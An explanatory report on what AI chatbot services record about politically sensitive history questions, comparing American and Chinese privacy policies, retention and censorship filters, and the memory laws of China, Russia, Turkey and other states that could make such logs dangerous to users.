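# What AI chatbot services record about politically sensitive questions on history, and what states could do with the records

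## What a chatbot service records, and why a question about history can be dangerous

A chatbot service is a website or app where people put questions to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers word by word. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini draw the most visitors. Chinese services include DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen and Baidu's chatbot. Most people ask for help with homework, code, recipes and medical worries. Some also ask about massacres, famines, wars and deportations that a government denies, plays down or forbids people to discuss, and the services record those questions much as they record any others. Who can read the records and what a state could do with them depend on the service, where its servers are and which government the user lives under.

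A user might ask a chatbot, "How many people were killed in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" On the night of 3 June, the Chinese army shot its way through the city to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. Officials soon gave figures of 200 to 300 dead, including soldiers. Outside estimates range from several hundred to several thousand, and the government has never allowed an independent count.

### From the keyboard to the archive

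What a user types, says or uploads is a prompt. The company usually holds something about the user before the first prompt arrives. In OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) the list begins with name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. With each request the browser then sends an internet address, the date and time, and details of the device. Such details about an exchange, as opposed to its words, are metadata. The stored record of prompt, answer and metadata together is the log. (OpenAI uses "log data" more narrowly, for part of the metadata, which can mislead anyone who reads its policy quickly.)

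In China, the account itself can reveal a user's legal identity. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) notes that Chinese services commonly require a code sent by text message, often only to mainland numbers, and that mainland numbers are linked to identity cards. Anyone with access to the phone companies' subscriber records can use the number to identify the account holder.

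An automatic filter then checks the prompt. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues put a question similar to the Beijing one, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", to five Chinese services, five times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the question before any web search and before the model began to answer. Baidu's service almost always let prompts through this stage and did its blocking later. Even when the user sees no answer, the company has received the question, because the filter runs on its servers.

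Filters can also flag a prompt or an account. In Doubao's traffic, the researchers found a risk field with values from 0 to 13, and every blocked exchange had one of four values. Qwen attached topic tags to prompts that it let through, and "Politics" and "Censorship" were among the most common. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies store these flags and tags with the account. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, calls on providers to detect "illegal or unhealthy" input and to suspend service for people who enter it repeatedly, or too often in one day. Providers probably count such input for each user, since they could hardly apply the rule otherwise. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology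 say it is unclear whether its more stringent parts can be enforced.

American services filter too. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and other tools that look for content that may break the law or the company's rules. Staff may then review what the tools flag. According to an OpenAI help page, the usual result is a warning or a blocked answer, and only rarely a ban. A death toll from 1989 should not ordinarily trigger such a filter. But Chinese and American services use the same general kind of tools, and the important difference is the list of things the tools look for. Such lists are easy to change, and the Chinese standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week.

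If the prompt passes, the service may search the web before it answers, which can send a version of the question to another company. Baidu's chatbot used the prompt itself as the search term, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao searched for variations on it. OpenAI lists search providers among the companies it discloses personal data to.

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that a language model keeps no trace of an exchange once it has produced its output. The app around the model stores chats and may bring facts from old conversations into new ones. Developers may also log the hidden intermediate steps by which a chatbot rewrites a prompt or works towards an answer, so the log can contain more than the user saw.

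A filter on the output can widen that gap. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, likewise describes DeepSeek deleting its own answers on sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen massacre. A company may still have an answer on its servers after removing it from the screen.

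The finished chat is now in the user's visible history, and the company can also use it in other ways. One is human review, in which staff or contractors read chats. Google (2026) tells Gemini users that reviewers, some from outside firms, see some of the data, and asks users not to enter anything confidential they would not want a reviewer to see. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the documents and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations.

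Another is training, in which stored chats are used to improve later models. According to Christakis's comparison, the four American services do this by default. DeepSeek's policy also permits it, though Christakis could not establish from the public interface how the default works. A state trying to find out who asked what would look to the chat log rather than the trained model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, they contain no list of who asked each question.

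Deleted data can remain on a company's systems for months. Google says, in a policy that covers its services generally, that complete removal takes about two months and that encrypted backups can last up to six. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) makes exceptions to deletion for legal duties, for security, and for text the company has already separated from the account for training. Even a temporary chat, which stays out of the visible history and usually out of training, can leave a copy for a time. While a copy exists, the company can be required by a law, court or agency to hand it over, which is known as compelled access.

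### Three places to run a model, and who holds the log

All of that assumes the user opens the developer's own app, which is the most common arrangement. The developer then holds the log. The DeepSeek app's developer is a company in Hangzhou, and DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company collects, processes and stores personal data in China.

People can also use the same model through a third party, so the model's name does not reliably show who holds the records. Some app makers send each prompt to the developer through an API, which lets one program call another. The app maker and the developer may then each hold a log. DeepSeek's policy does not cover what such apps collect and refers their users to the app maker, while OpenAI's contracts with business customers govern API content. Other firms download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it on machines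 they control, in which case the log belongs to the host. A company running DeepSeek's files on its own servers in Virginia has no technical need to send anything to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

The last option is to run a model on one's own computer. Christakis points out that no provider then trains on, reviews or retains the conversations, but that the model is typically smaller and weaker and takes some skill and hardware to set up. Any record stays on the computer, and anyone who seizes the computer can look for it.

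Running a model at home does not guarantee a straight answer, even if it keeps the question private. Fortune (2025) ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop and got answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. The model did not answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but it did answer the same question about Donald Trump. Human Rights in China relays a user's report that a locally run DeepSeek model repeated propaganda lines.

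A chatbot that runs on the user's own device may still keep a log. If a provider supplies a service with the model built into a phone or computer, the Chinese standard requires safety logs and a way to upload them when the device goes online or export them locally. This rule applies to providers, and a person who downloads a model's files and runs them with independent software is not using that kind of service.

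### Official narratives and the questions that cross them

An official narrative is the account of the past that a state promotes and may protect by law. A sensitive historical query is a question whose premise or truthful answer contradicts such an account. The Beijing question is sensitive because of its truthful answer. China's government does not deny that people died, but it defends the crackdown as the correct response to political turmoil, and a truthful answer has to explain why the official figures are in doubt.

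The wording of a question can also express a political view. Historians' estimates of the deaths in China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. The Communist Party long blamed mainly natural disasters, though it conceded in 1981 that its own policies had done serious damage. Anyone who asks how many people Mao's policies starved is blaming those policies for the deaths.

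In Russia, the events of 1939 are a sensitive subject. That year the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany, agreed in a secret protocol to divide eastern Europe, and sent the Red Army into Poland in September. Russian leaders now present the pact as a defensive step that the Western powers forced on Moscow, so the word "invade" makes "Why did the Soviet Union invade Poland?" an awkward question. A single word can also make a question about Turkey sensitive. The Turkish government accepts that great numbers of Armenians died in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 onwards but rejects the word "genocide", which most scholars of the subject use.

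Only some questions about history are off limits, and which ones they are depends on the country. The Chinese standard recommends testing models on questions that they should *not* refuse, including some about China's history and its "heroic martyrs". *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) notes that a growing number of countries recognise the Holodomor, the man-made famine of the 1930s that fell most heavily on Soviet Ukraine, as a genocide. Russia does not, so a question that a pupil in Kyiv might ask for an essay would challenge the state's version of history if someone asked it in Moscow.

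### Why this is a separate kind of secret

Companies warn users about the kinds of information people already consider private, such as health and money. DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive data, and its examples include health, religious beliefs, sexuality and immigration status. The examples don't mention political opinions or views about history, although European data protection law counts political opinions as sensitive.

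A person whose diagnosis leaks typically fears an employer, an insurer, a relative or a blackmailer, and can at least in principle turn to a court or a regulator. A person who asks a sensitive question about history normally fears the state, which may have written the official narrative, passed the law that protects it and employed the police who enforce that law. Health questions give people reason to fear the state only in exceptional cases, such as some questions in some American states after the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022.

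People generally realise that a diagnosis is sensitive when they type it, but a question about the past can be harmless when asked and suspect later, because governments revise their histories. In 1989 the Soviet parliament condemned the secret protocol to the 1939 Nazi-Soviet pact; thirty years later, Russia's leaders were defending the pact. In Hong Kong, crowds held a candlelit vigil for the dead of Tiananmen every June for three decades, until the police banned it in 2020 and prosecutors later charged its organisers under the national security law. Chatbots arrived too late to record questions asked before that reversal, but logs that a company keeps for as long as the account exists, as DeepSeek does with what users enter, could still be there for the next one. Many legal systems bar punishment for an act that was lawful at the time, but an official could still consult an old log in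 a background check. The policies and traffic measurements contain no evidence that this has happened.

A question often reveals very little about the person who asked it. A teacher may ask how many died in order to check a textbook, and a loyal party member may ask in order to rebut a foreigner. Four of the Chinese services blocked the prompt "What does 'May 35th' mean?" when it was asked in Chinese. Chinese internet users adopted the phrase as a code for 4 June (four days after 31 May) to get round filters. Someone who uses the code in conversation may well be a dissident, but someone who asks what it means apparently doesn't know. The filter treats both as sensitive, so an official who saw only the flag could not tell them apart. OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users, but that promise does not bind anyone else who later obtains the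 log.

Chat can also supply the personal context that a bare question lacks. Christakis contrasts the short, disconnected queries that people give a search engine with the long narratives that they give a chatbot. Makhortykh and colleagues, writing about the memory of atrocities, view much the same feature more favorably, because a person can carry on a private conversation about a terrible event and go deeper each time. Suppose the user who asked about Beijing adds that an aunt was a student there that spring and never spoke of it again. The added detail may well improve the answer, but it also puts information about the user's family in the log.

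### State-linked platforms, and what counts as evidence

How much this matters depends on how closely the service is tied to the state. A state-linked platform is a service that a state owns, partly owns, licenses or can direct by law, and the degree of control varies widely. GigaChat, a Russian chatbot, belongs to Sberbank, a bank in which the Russian state holds just over half the shares. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, but China requires public chatbots to have government approval. Ablove and colleagues cite a count of 188 approved providers as of 2024. They also cite reports that the authorities ordered two sites to close in July 2023 for operating without meeting the legal requirements.

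DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company are also listed as drafters of the Chinese safety standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. This is weak evidence of state control, since firms and agencies write technical standards together in many countries. A state's power to demand logs is not enough to make a service state-linked either. An American court can order OpenAI to produce a log, and by that test practically every service in the world would be state-linked. The link is closer when the state that can demand the log also decides which answers the service may give.

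Direct evidence of all this is uneven. A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, and Christakis, who read five companies' documents closely, does not claim to have audited their practices. Traffic measurements like those by Ablove and colleagues capture what passes between browser and server, but not what happens on the server. A leaked database contains real logs, but only from a company that failed to protect them. A court file that quotes a defendant's prompts is far stronger proof that records were used, but such files are least likely to become public in the countries where they would matter most.

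## What the companies' own policies say

Privacy policies and terms of use are the easiest evidence to obtain about chat logs, since companies publish them. They also have some legal force in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, can require a company to disclose what it does with personal data and to abide by those disclosures. Few users read these documents, and the terms that matter for a given chat are often on a help page or in a settings menu.

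### Two comparative readings

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers, at Stanford University, started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents that the sign-up screens and settings pointed to. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They compared these with a list of practices drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States. They coded the documents by hand because they did not trust language models to be accurate, and a second person checked each coder's work.

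Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, covered five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and looked at more of what a user sees. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, Christakis captured their policies, terms, help pages, settings screens and product announcements. The study covers adults typing into the ordinary consumer apps and excludes business contracts and API access. Where the documents did not cover a point or contradicted one another, Christakis recorded this as a finding instead of guessing.

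The Stanford team concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. The team relied instead on a notice inside the chatbot, which warns that Amazon may review and keep conversations and use them to improve its models. Anthropic was the exception until September 2025, training on chats with Claude only if the user had agreed. Since then it has trained on them unless the user objects.

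On at least two of the five services, according to Christakis, a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. Few users who have turned training off would expect that marking down an evasive answer about 1989 on those services releases the entire exchange for training.

### How long the text stays, and who reads it

For anyone worried about what a state could do with their chats, the training setting matters mainly because it can affect how long the company keeps them. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise, though Christakis notes that deleting a chat overrides the longer period. A government's position on commemorating a historical event can change in less than five years, as Hong Kong's did on the Tiananmen vigil.

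Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chooses 3 or 36 months. If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user has deleted the original. King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. They also write that all six companies seem to keep *some* chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations and quality checks, so the other three have not promised to delete everything eventually.

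Christakis found a still longer retention period, seven years, for safety scores, which a provider assigns to chats when it checks them for abuse. The provider can therefore keep a score after deleting the chat itself. Anyone who obtained only the score would learn that a filter had flagged something, but not what the user had asked.

Of the five services that Christakis studied, only Gemini warns users about human review in the app itself. Removing the account name from a chat before a reviewer sees it may not hide who the user is. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. A user can supply such information without typing a name, for example by mentioning an aunt who was a student in Beijing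 in the spring of 1989, and perhaps her university.

Of the six American developers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. OpenAI (2026) states in the April edition of its policy that it may remove identifying details from data and will not try to reverse the process "unless required by law". The exception is reasonable, since a company can't promise to disobey a court, but it means the promise protects users least from states.

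Stored chats now also have a commercial use. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan. Personalised advertising is on by default, and if the memory feature is also on, the company uses past chats to choose the advertisements. Christakis found no such advertising in the other four services. Such advertising gives a company a business reason to keep old conversations and work out what they are about, although it does not involve a government.

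The table compares five services. The retention periods for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come mainly from King and colleagues, and the entries for DeepSeek and Kimi come from the companies' own 2026 documents.

| Service | Operator and storage | Retention period | Training default | Human review | Temporary chat | Disclosure to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | American company | No fixed limit for saved chats | On, with an opt-out | Yes | Offered; stays out of history and memory | To meet legal obligations |
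| Gemini | American company | 18 months, or 3 or 36 by choice; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | On | Yes, with a warning in the app | Offered | Where the law requires it |
| Claude | American company | 30 days after opting out of training, otherwise 5 years | On, with an opt-out | Right reserved | Offered | Where the law requires it |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company; stored in China | As long as the account exists; longer after a breach of terms | On, with a switch to turn it off | Right reserved | None mentioned in the policy | On a "good faith belief" that it is necessary |
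| Kimi | Chinese company; stored in mainland China | As long as the service needs it | On, with an opt-out on request | Selected employees, for business needs | None mentioned in the policy | Without consent for national security, criminal cases and government instructions |

### DeepSeek's policy, clause by clause

DeepSeek's current privacy policy, dated 10 February 2026, states that it directly collects, processes and stores users' data in China. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told users that it stored their information on secure servers there. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis's article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that older wording, still in the December 2025 version, allowed for the data to be either provided directly by the user or transferred by DeepSeek or a third party. The word "directly" matters legally because Europe's special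 rules on sending personal data abroad apply when one organisation passes data to another. Regulators do not count it as a transfer when a person in Lyon types a question into an app run from Hangzhou. The rest of European data protection law can still apply to DeepSeek, but a regulator then has to enforce it against a company in China.

DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account. Users can delete their chat history in the settings, but the policy sets no deadline for removing deleted chats from the servers. It also lists broad reasons for keeping data, including legal obligations, legal claims and a "legitimate business interest" such as improving the service or its security.

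The list of data that DeepSeek may use to improve and train its technology has grown. In the 2025 version of its policy, the section for European users listed what they typed, their messages to the company, device and network information, and log information. The 2026 version adds account data, location data and cookies. DeepSeek now also allows other companies in its group to use personal data to train foundation models, the large general models behind its chatbot.

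DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026), dated 27 March, imply that chats are used for training by default, since users who object can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". DeepSeek promises to encrypt the chats and strip them of identifying details first. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, makes the same promise in nearly the same words. Both promises apply to the copy used for training, while the original log has to stay attached to the account so that users can see their own history.

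DeepSeek reserves the right to "access, preserve, and share" personal data with police, public authorities, copyright holders and others if it has a "good faith belief" that this is necessary for certain purposes. That phrase, which American companies also use in their policies, leaves the first judgement to the company and does not by itself require a court order. For European users, DeepSeek adds that its duties include answering a valid legal request, such as an order from a law enforcement agency or a court. On that wording, a police order would be enough. The data DeepSeek may process for this purpose includes the user's input, so the clause covers the question as well as the user's account details and internet address.

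The policy also says that if a user violates any of DeepSeek's "terms, policies or guidelines", the company may keep that user's personal data for as long as it needs to deal with the violation. This provision was already in the 2025 version and sets no maximum period. How widely it applies depends on what counts as a violation, which the terms of use explain.

### Whether a forbidden question breaks the rules

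DeepSeek's current English terms have no rule about history. They ban ten kinds of content, including hate speech, pornography and chatbots that impersonate celebrities, and a question about the death toll in Beijing doesn't clearly fit any of them.

The question could still breach DeepSeek's terms indirectly. The terms ban using the service for illegal purposes, which include violating "regulatory policies" as well as laws, or for purposes that could seriously harm society. Mainland Chinese law governs the terms, and either side can take a dispute to the courts in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its registered office. Users also guarantee that their inputs and the resulting outputs will not break any law that applies to them. The guarantee about outputs is the harshest of these terms, because it makes users responsible for the model's answers. Someone who asks how many people died on 4 June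 cannot know beforehand whether the answer will include a figure that Chinese regulators forbid.

A bare question about 1989 is therefore not a clear breach, but the terms leave DeepSeek room to treat it as one, and DeepSeek reserves the right to judge violations itself. It could then warn the user, restrict or close the account, or bar the person from registering again. If DeepSeek suspects that the user has broken the law, under the terms it "will" retain the relevant records, report to "the competent authorities in accordance with the law" and cooperate with their investigations. The terms do not specify which country's authorities are competent when the user lives outside China.

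If someone asks the Beijing question on a Monday and deletes their account on the Tuesday, DeepSeek's main reason for keeping the question would normally end with the account. But if the company had recorded a suspected violation on the Monday, it would have another reason to keep the question, with no end date, and perhaps a duty to report it. This is an inference from the two documents read together, and neither shows that DeepSeek has ever done this over a question about history.

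An older document, DeepSeek's *User Agreement* of October 2023 for the test version of its chatbot, was much more explicit. It prohibited users from entering anything that would induce the model to produce output that, among other things, insulted martyrs or denied their deeds, whitewashed wars of aggression, damaged the honour of the state or spread rumours. In official Chinese usage, martyrs are people who died for the revolution or the country, and "wars of aggression" refers mainly to Japan's invasion of China. The rule applied to input, so a question could break it even if the user never published the answer. Asking whether the heroes of a famous battle really did what the textbook claims could well have broken the rule.

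The same agreement required users to register under their real names and allowed DeepSeek to review inputs and outputs by hand as well as by machine. By 2026 the English terms no longer included the rule on martyrs, an email address was enough to register, and the clause on review mentioned only "technical means". The shorter list may just suit an international audience better. It may also make little practical difference, because users must still obey every applicable law and Chinese law still governs the contract.

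The 2023 agreement also forbade users to evade the filters with variant spellings and words that sound alike. Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which its Singapore company issued in January, similarly banned "text variations, random characters, homophones" and other ways of evading safety filters. The code "May 35th" is one such disguise. Under these rules the disguise can itself be a violation, so a cautious user who uses one can be worse off than a user who asks the question plainly. The terms allowed Moonshot to report violations to the authorities. They also allowed it to publish the results of its enforcement where the law permitted, which is unusual for a chatbot company.

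Z.ai, another Chinese developer, goes further in one respect by prohibiting harm to the "national interests of any country or jurisdiction" in its *Terms of Use*. Read literally, this clause would protect the official narratives of Russia and Turkey as well as China's. Z.ai probably did not have the Armenian genocide in mind, and such a broad clause is hard to apply consistently. But its breadth gives the company a contractual reason to act if a government complains.

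### What Kimi's policy adds

Kimi has a separate and more detailed policy, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), which has been in force since August and names a Beijing company as the operator. Users register with a mobile phone number or log in through an account such as WeChat. The company's list of device and log information includes the user's ID, IP address, phone carrier, time of access and the content of the conversation. A mainland Chinese phone number is linked to an identity card, so the company holds most of what anyone would need to connect a question with a legal name.

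Moonshot sets no fixed retention period and keeps personal information for as long as the service requires, unless the law provides otherwise. It also stores regular backups in different places. Users can delete chats and close accounts, but if deletion or anonymisation is technically difficult, Moonshot promises only to stop using the data except to store and secure it. Anyone with the power to demand that data could therefore still obtain it.

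The policy also sets out when Chinese law allows the company to process personal information without consent, for example for national security, criminal investigation or "instructions from government authorities". An instruction is less formal than a court order, and the policy does not specify who may give one or in what form. Moonshot may well be more candid here than its competitors, since any company operating in China is under the same law whether or not its policy mentions it.

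Moonshot AI users who want to opt out of training have to write to customer support and prove their identity, and the company then has 30 days to register the choice, according to its help page *Data Usage and Sharing*. The opt-out covers both old and new conversations across the whole account, so a user cannot withdraw a single question. It does not delete the conversation history, so it does little for someone who is worried about the police rather than about training.

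### Whether an opinion about the past is protected

Moonshot names voiceprints and precise location as sensitive data. Like DeepSeek, it does not name political or historical opinion. The list of sensitive information in Chinese data protection law includes religious belief but not political opinion.

California's law has a similar gap. Its list of sensitive data, as King and colleagues give it, covers health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, union membership and "religious or philosophical beliefs", but not political views. It would be a stretch to call a view of the Holodomor a philosophical belief, though a lawyer might try. The omission matters beyond California because all six American developers have to comply with this law when they serve people there, and they tend to write one policy for the whole country. If Microsoft uses the Californian definition when it removes "sensitive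 personal data" from chats before training, a user's political views could remain in the training data.

European law protects political opinions, but a question is not quite an opinion. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data can belong to a protected category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. By that reasoning, a long series of questions about Soviet crimes might qualify, even though a single question would not.

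The proposals for reform have much the same gap. Christakis recommends a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations, with no training, no advertising, strict limits on storage and as little human review as possible. The example given is a mode labelled for health and wellbeing. A mode labelled for forbidden history would be a bad idea, because opening it would reveal to the company what the user was about to ask. To protect this kind of question, a mode would have to cover every topic.

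### Promises and practice

A company's practice can depart from its policy in either direction. King and colleagues assume that a company which "may" train on chats does so unless it explicitly denies it. That is sensible for training, because the company has an obvious motive, but it would be a mistake to read clauses on reporting users to the authorities the same way. DeepSeek's terms would be the same whether it had never reported a foreigner for asking about Tiananmen or did so every week.

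Companies can also do things their policies do not disclose, or be unable to keep their promises. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. OpenAI had told users it would delete their chats, but a court order that year made it suspend the deletion.

The policies also change quickly. By autumn 2025, Anthropic had reversed the training rule in Claude's May 2025 policy. DeepSeek may revise its terms to keep up with new laws and regulations, and it treats continued use of the service as acceptance. A user can therefore ask a question under one set of rules and, by continuing to use the service, accept another while the question is still in the log.

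## What laws forbid people to say about the past, and what they require of platforms

DeepSeek's terms forbid illegal use but don't list what is illegal, so a user has to consult Chinese law to find out whether a question about 1989 breaks them. Two kinds of law are relevant: memory laws, which punish or restrict certain statements about the past, and platform laws, which set what companies must record about their users, how long they must keep it and when they must hand it over. Legislators wrote most memory laws for people who publish, and these laws usually don't cover a private question to a chatbot. Platform laws still apply, so a person who has committed no offence can leave a record that the police can obtain.

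### What the memory laws punish

China's Law on the Protection of Heroes and Martyrs took effect in May 2018. Article 22 bans distorting, defaming or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs. It also bans insulting them in public places, on the internet, or in broadcasts, films and publications. Article 299-1, added to the Criminal Law in March 2021, punishes insulting or slandering heroes and martyrs with up to three years in prison if the act harms the public interest and the circumstances are serious. Since January 2026, police have also been able to detain people for up to 15 days in less serious cases, under Article 35 of the revised law on public order penalties.

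A user in China who asks a chatbot whether a martyr's legend is true is probably not committing a crime, though posting the same doubt on a social network could be one. Article 299-1 does not contain the word "publicly", but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a question harmed the public interest when only a filter had processed it.

The law on martyrs is little help in predicting what might follow from a question about Tiananmen. No published Chinese statute names the killings of June 1989 as a forbidden subject. Prosecutors who want to punish people for commemorating the killings use broad offences, such as inciting subversion (Article 105 of the Criminal Law) or "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" (Article 293). In 2019 a court in Chengdu convicted four men of picking quarrels over a liquor whose label punned on the date. Those men had done more than ask a question, since they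 had offered a product for sale, but the offences are so broad that no lawyer could promise a user that a question is safe.

Russia's main memory law is Article 354.1 of the Criminal Code, on the "rehabilitation of Nazism". According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, almost forty deputies sponsored the bill in July 2013, it stalled for more than half a year, and Putin signed a new version in May 2014. In MELA Project's translation, *Federal Law No. 128-FZ of 5 May 2014* (2019), the law forbids publicly denying the facts established by the Nuremberg tribunal, approving of the crimes it judged, or spreading "knowingly false information on the activities of the USSR" during the Second World War.

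The clause on Soviet activities is the one that affects questions about 1939. In 2016 a court in Perm fined a mechanic, Vladimir Luzgin, 200,000 roubles for reposting an article that described the Soviet Union and Germany as attacking Poland together. *ВС России напомнил о недопустимости искажения исторических фактов*, a notice from the Supreme Court of Russia, describes a similar case. On Victory Day in 2021, Marina Zheleznyakova, then a regional deputy leader of the liberal party Yabloko, posted in a messaging app that the Soviet leadership was to blame for unleashing the war and for its many victims. She was fined 2 million roubles, and in September 2026 the Supreme Court refused to overturn the fine. The notice mentions that the post was open to an unlimited number of readers, which would not have been true if she had put the same thought to a chatbot as a question.

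Since July 2021, Article 6.1 of the law on commemorating the Soviet victory has also forbidden people to publicly equate the aims and actions of the Soviet leadership and army with those of Nazi Germany, or to deny the decisive role of the Soviet people in defeating it. Article 13.48 of the Code of Administrative Offences, added in 2022, sets the penalty at a small fine or up to 15 days' detention.

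Russia is still adding such laws. Meduza's *Putin signs law criminalizing denial of Nazi genocide of Soviet people* (2026) reports a fine of up to 3 million roubles or up to three years in prison for denying that genocide or insulting the memory of its victims. The Duma, parliament's lower house, had adopted the bill unanimously on 24 March, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (KHPG). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Госдума VIII созыва приняла 19 законов, направленных на защиту исторической памяти* (2026) counts 19 laws on protecting historical memory that the outgoing Duma had passed by September, though some only create commemorative days or extend benefits to veterans.

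Turkey has no law that mentions the Armenian genocide. Prosecutors have instead used Article 301 of the Penal Code, which sets a prison sentence of six months to two years for publicly degrading the Turkish nation or state. Since 2008 they have needed the justice minister's permission for each case, and prosecutions have become much rarer. A separate 1951 law bans publicly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder.

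Rwanda's 2018 law on genocide ideology makes it a crime to claim in public that there was a "double genocide" in 1994, punishable by five to seven years in prison. Lithuania punishes public denial of Soviet as well as Nazi crimes if the denial is threatening or insulting, or disturbs public order. Someone who travels from Vilnius to Moscow may be prosecuted there for repeating an account of 1940 that Lithuanian law protects.

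Some democracies ban Holocaust denial with laws similar in form to the Nuremberg clause in Russia's Article 354.1. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code allows up to five years in prison for a person who denies or plays down the Nazi genocide "publicly or in a meeting", in a way likely to disturb the public peace. Germany has no equivalent of the Russian clause on Soviet activities, which protects the state's own predecessor from criticism. France has punished public denial since 1990, with up to a year in prison. The United States has no such law, and its constitution would almost certainly not permit one. The European Court of Human Rights has generally upheld convictions for Holocaust denial, but in 2015 it ruled against Switzerland for convicting Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide an international lie.

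The word "publicly" recurs in these laws, which matters to chatbot users because a prompt has no audience apart from the company. But several services let users turn a chat into a link that anyone can open with one click, and a user who posts a chatbot's answer under their own name is publishing in the ordinary way.

### Russia's penalty for searching

Russia now has one law that applies to readers, Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The draft published by OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, defined the offence as "searching for knowingly extremist materials and gaining access to them", including with tools that get round blocks. The adopted text adds that the search must be deliberate. The fine is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, or roughly 35 to 60 dollars.

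Meduza's *The crime of reading*, an explainer written when the Duma had just approved the clause, concludes that a person probably has to both search for the material and open it to be liable, because the clause joins the two acts with "and" where other articles of the code use "or". *Liability to be introduced for online information searches in Russia* (2025), by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, also concludes that a search alone should not be punishable, and adds that the authorities have to prove the person knew the search was unlawful.

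"Extremist" material comes in two classes. The first is the material on the justice ministry's federal list, which had more than 5,400 entries in July 2025 according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. The list includes books, songs, images and videos, often described too briefly for anyone to recognise them. The second class is unlisted, and ADVANT Beiten and Meduza both read it as any document that calls for extremist activity or justifies it. The New Times' *From September 1, fines will be imposed for searching* (2025) limits this class to works by Nazi and fascist leaders, but the definition it refers to mentions those works as examples, so the wider reading is more natural.

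Some entries on the list are about history. In 2015, Russia added *Soviet Genocide in Ukraine*, an essay by Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide". If a student in Moscow asks a chatbot, "Was the Holodomor a genocide?", the article should not apply, however unwelcome the answer, because the student has not looked for any listed text. But if the student asks for Lemkin's essay by name and the chatbot finds and displays it, both parts of the offence are arguably present. The article covers internet searches without limiting them to search engines, and a chatbot that looks things up online performs a search on the user's instructions.

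Most real exchanges would be less clear. A chatbot may summarise the essay from its training without opening a copy, and a court would then have to decide whether a paraphrase gives "access" to the listed material. A chatbot researching an innocent question may also come across a listed page that the user did not intend to find. If the chatbot refuses a request, the user has searched for the material without accessing it. A model that runs offline on the user's own computer appears to fall outside the article.

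Officials have not clarified how to apply the test of intent. They said that only people who methodically look for banned content need worry, but did not explain how the authorities would tell them apart from everyone else, according to Associated Press' *Putin signs a bill punishing online searches for information deemed ‘extremist’* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that Artem Sheykin, a senator who defended the amendments, could not explain it either. Some of the government's supporters objected, including Margarita Simonyan, head of the state broadcaster RT, who wondered how she would now investigate banned organisations in order to shame them.

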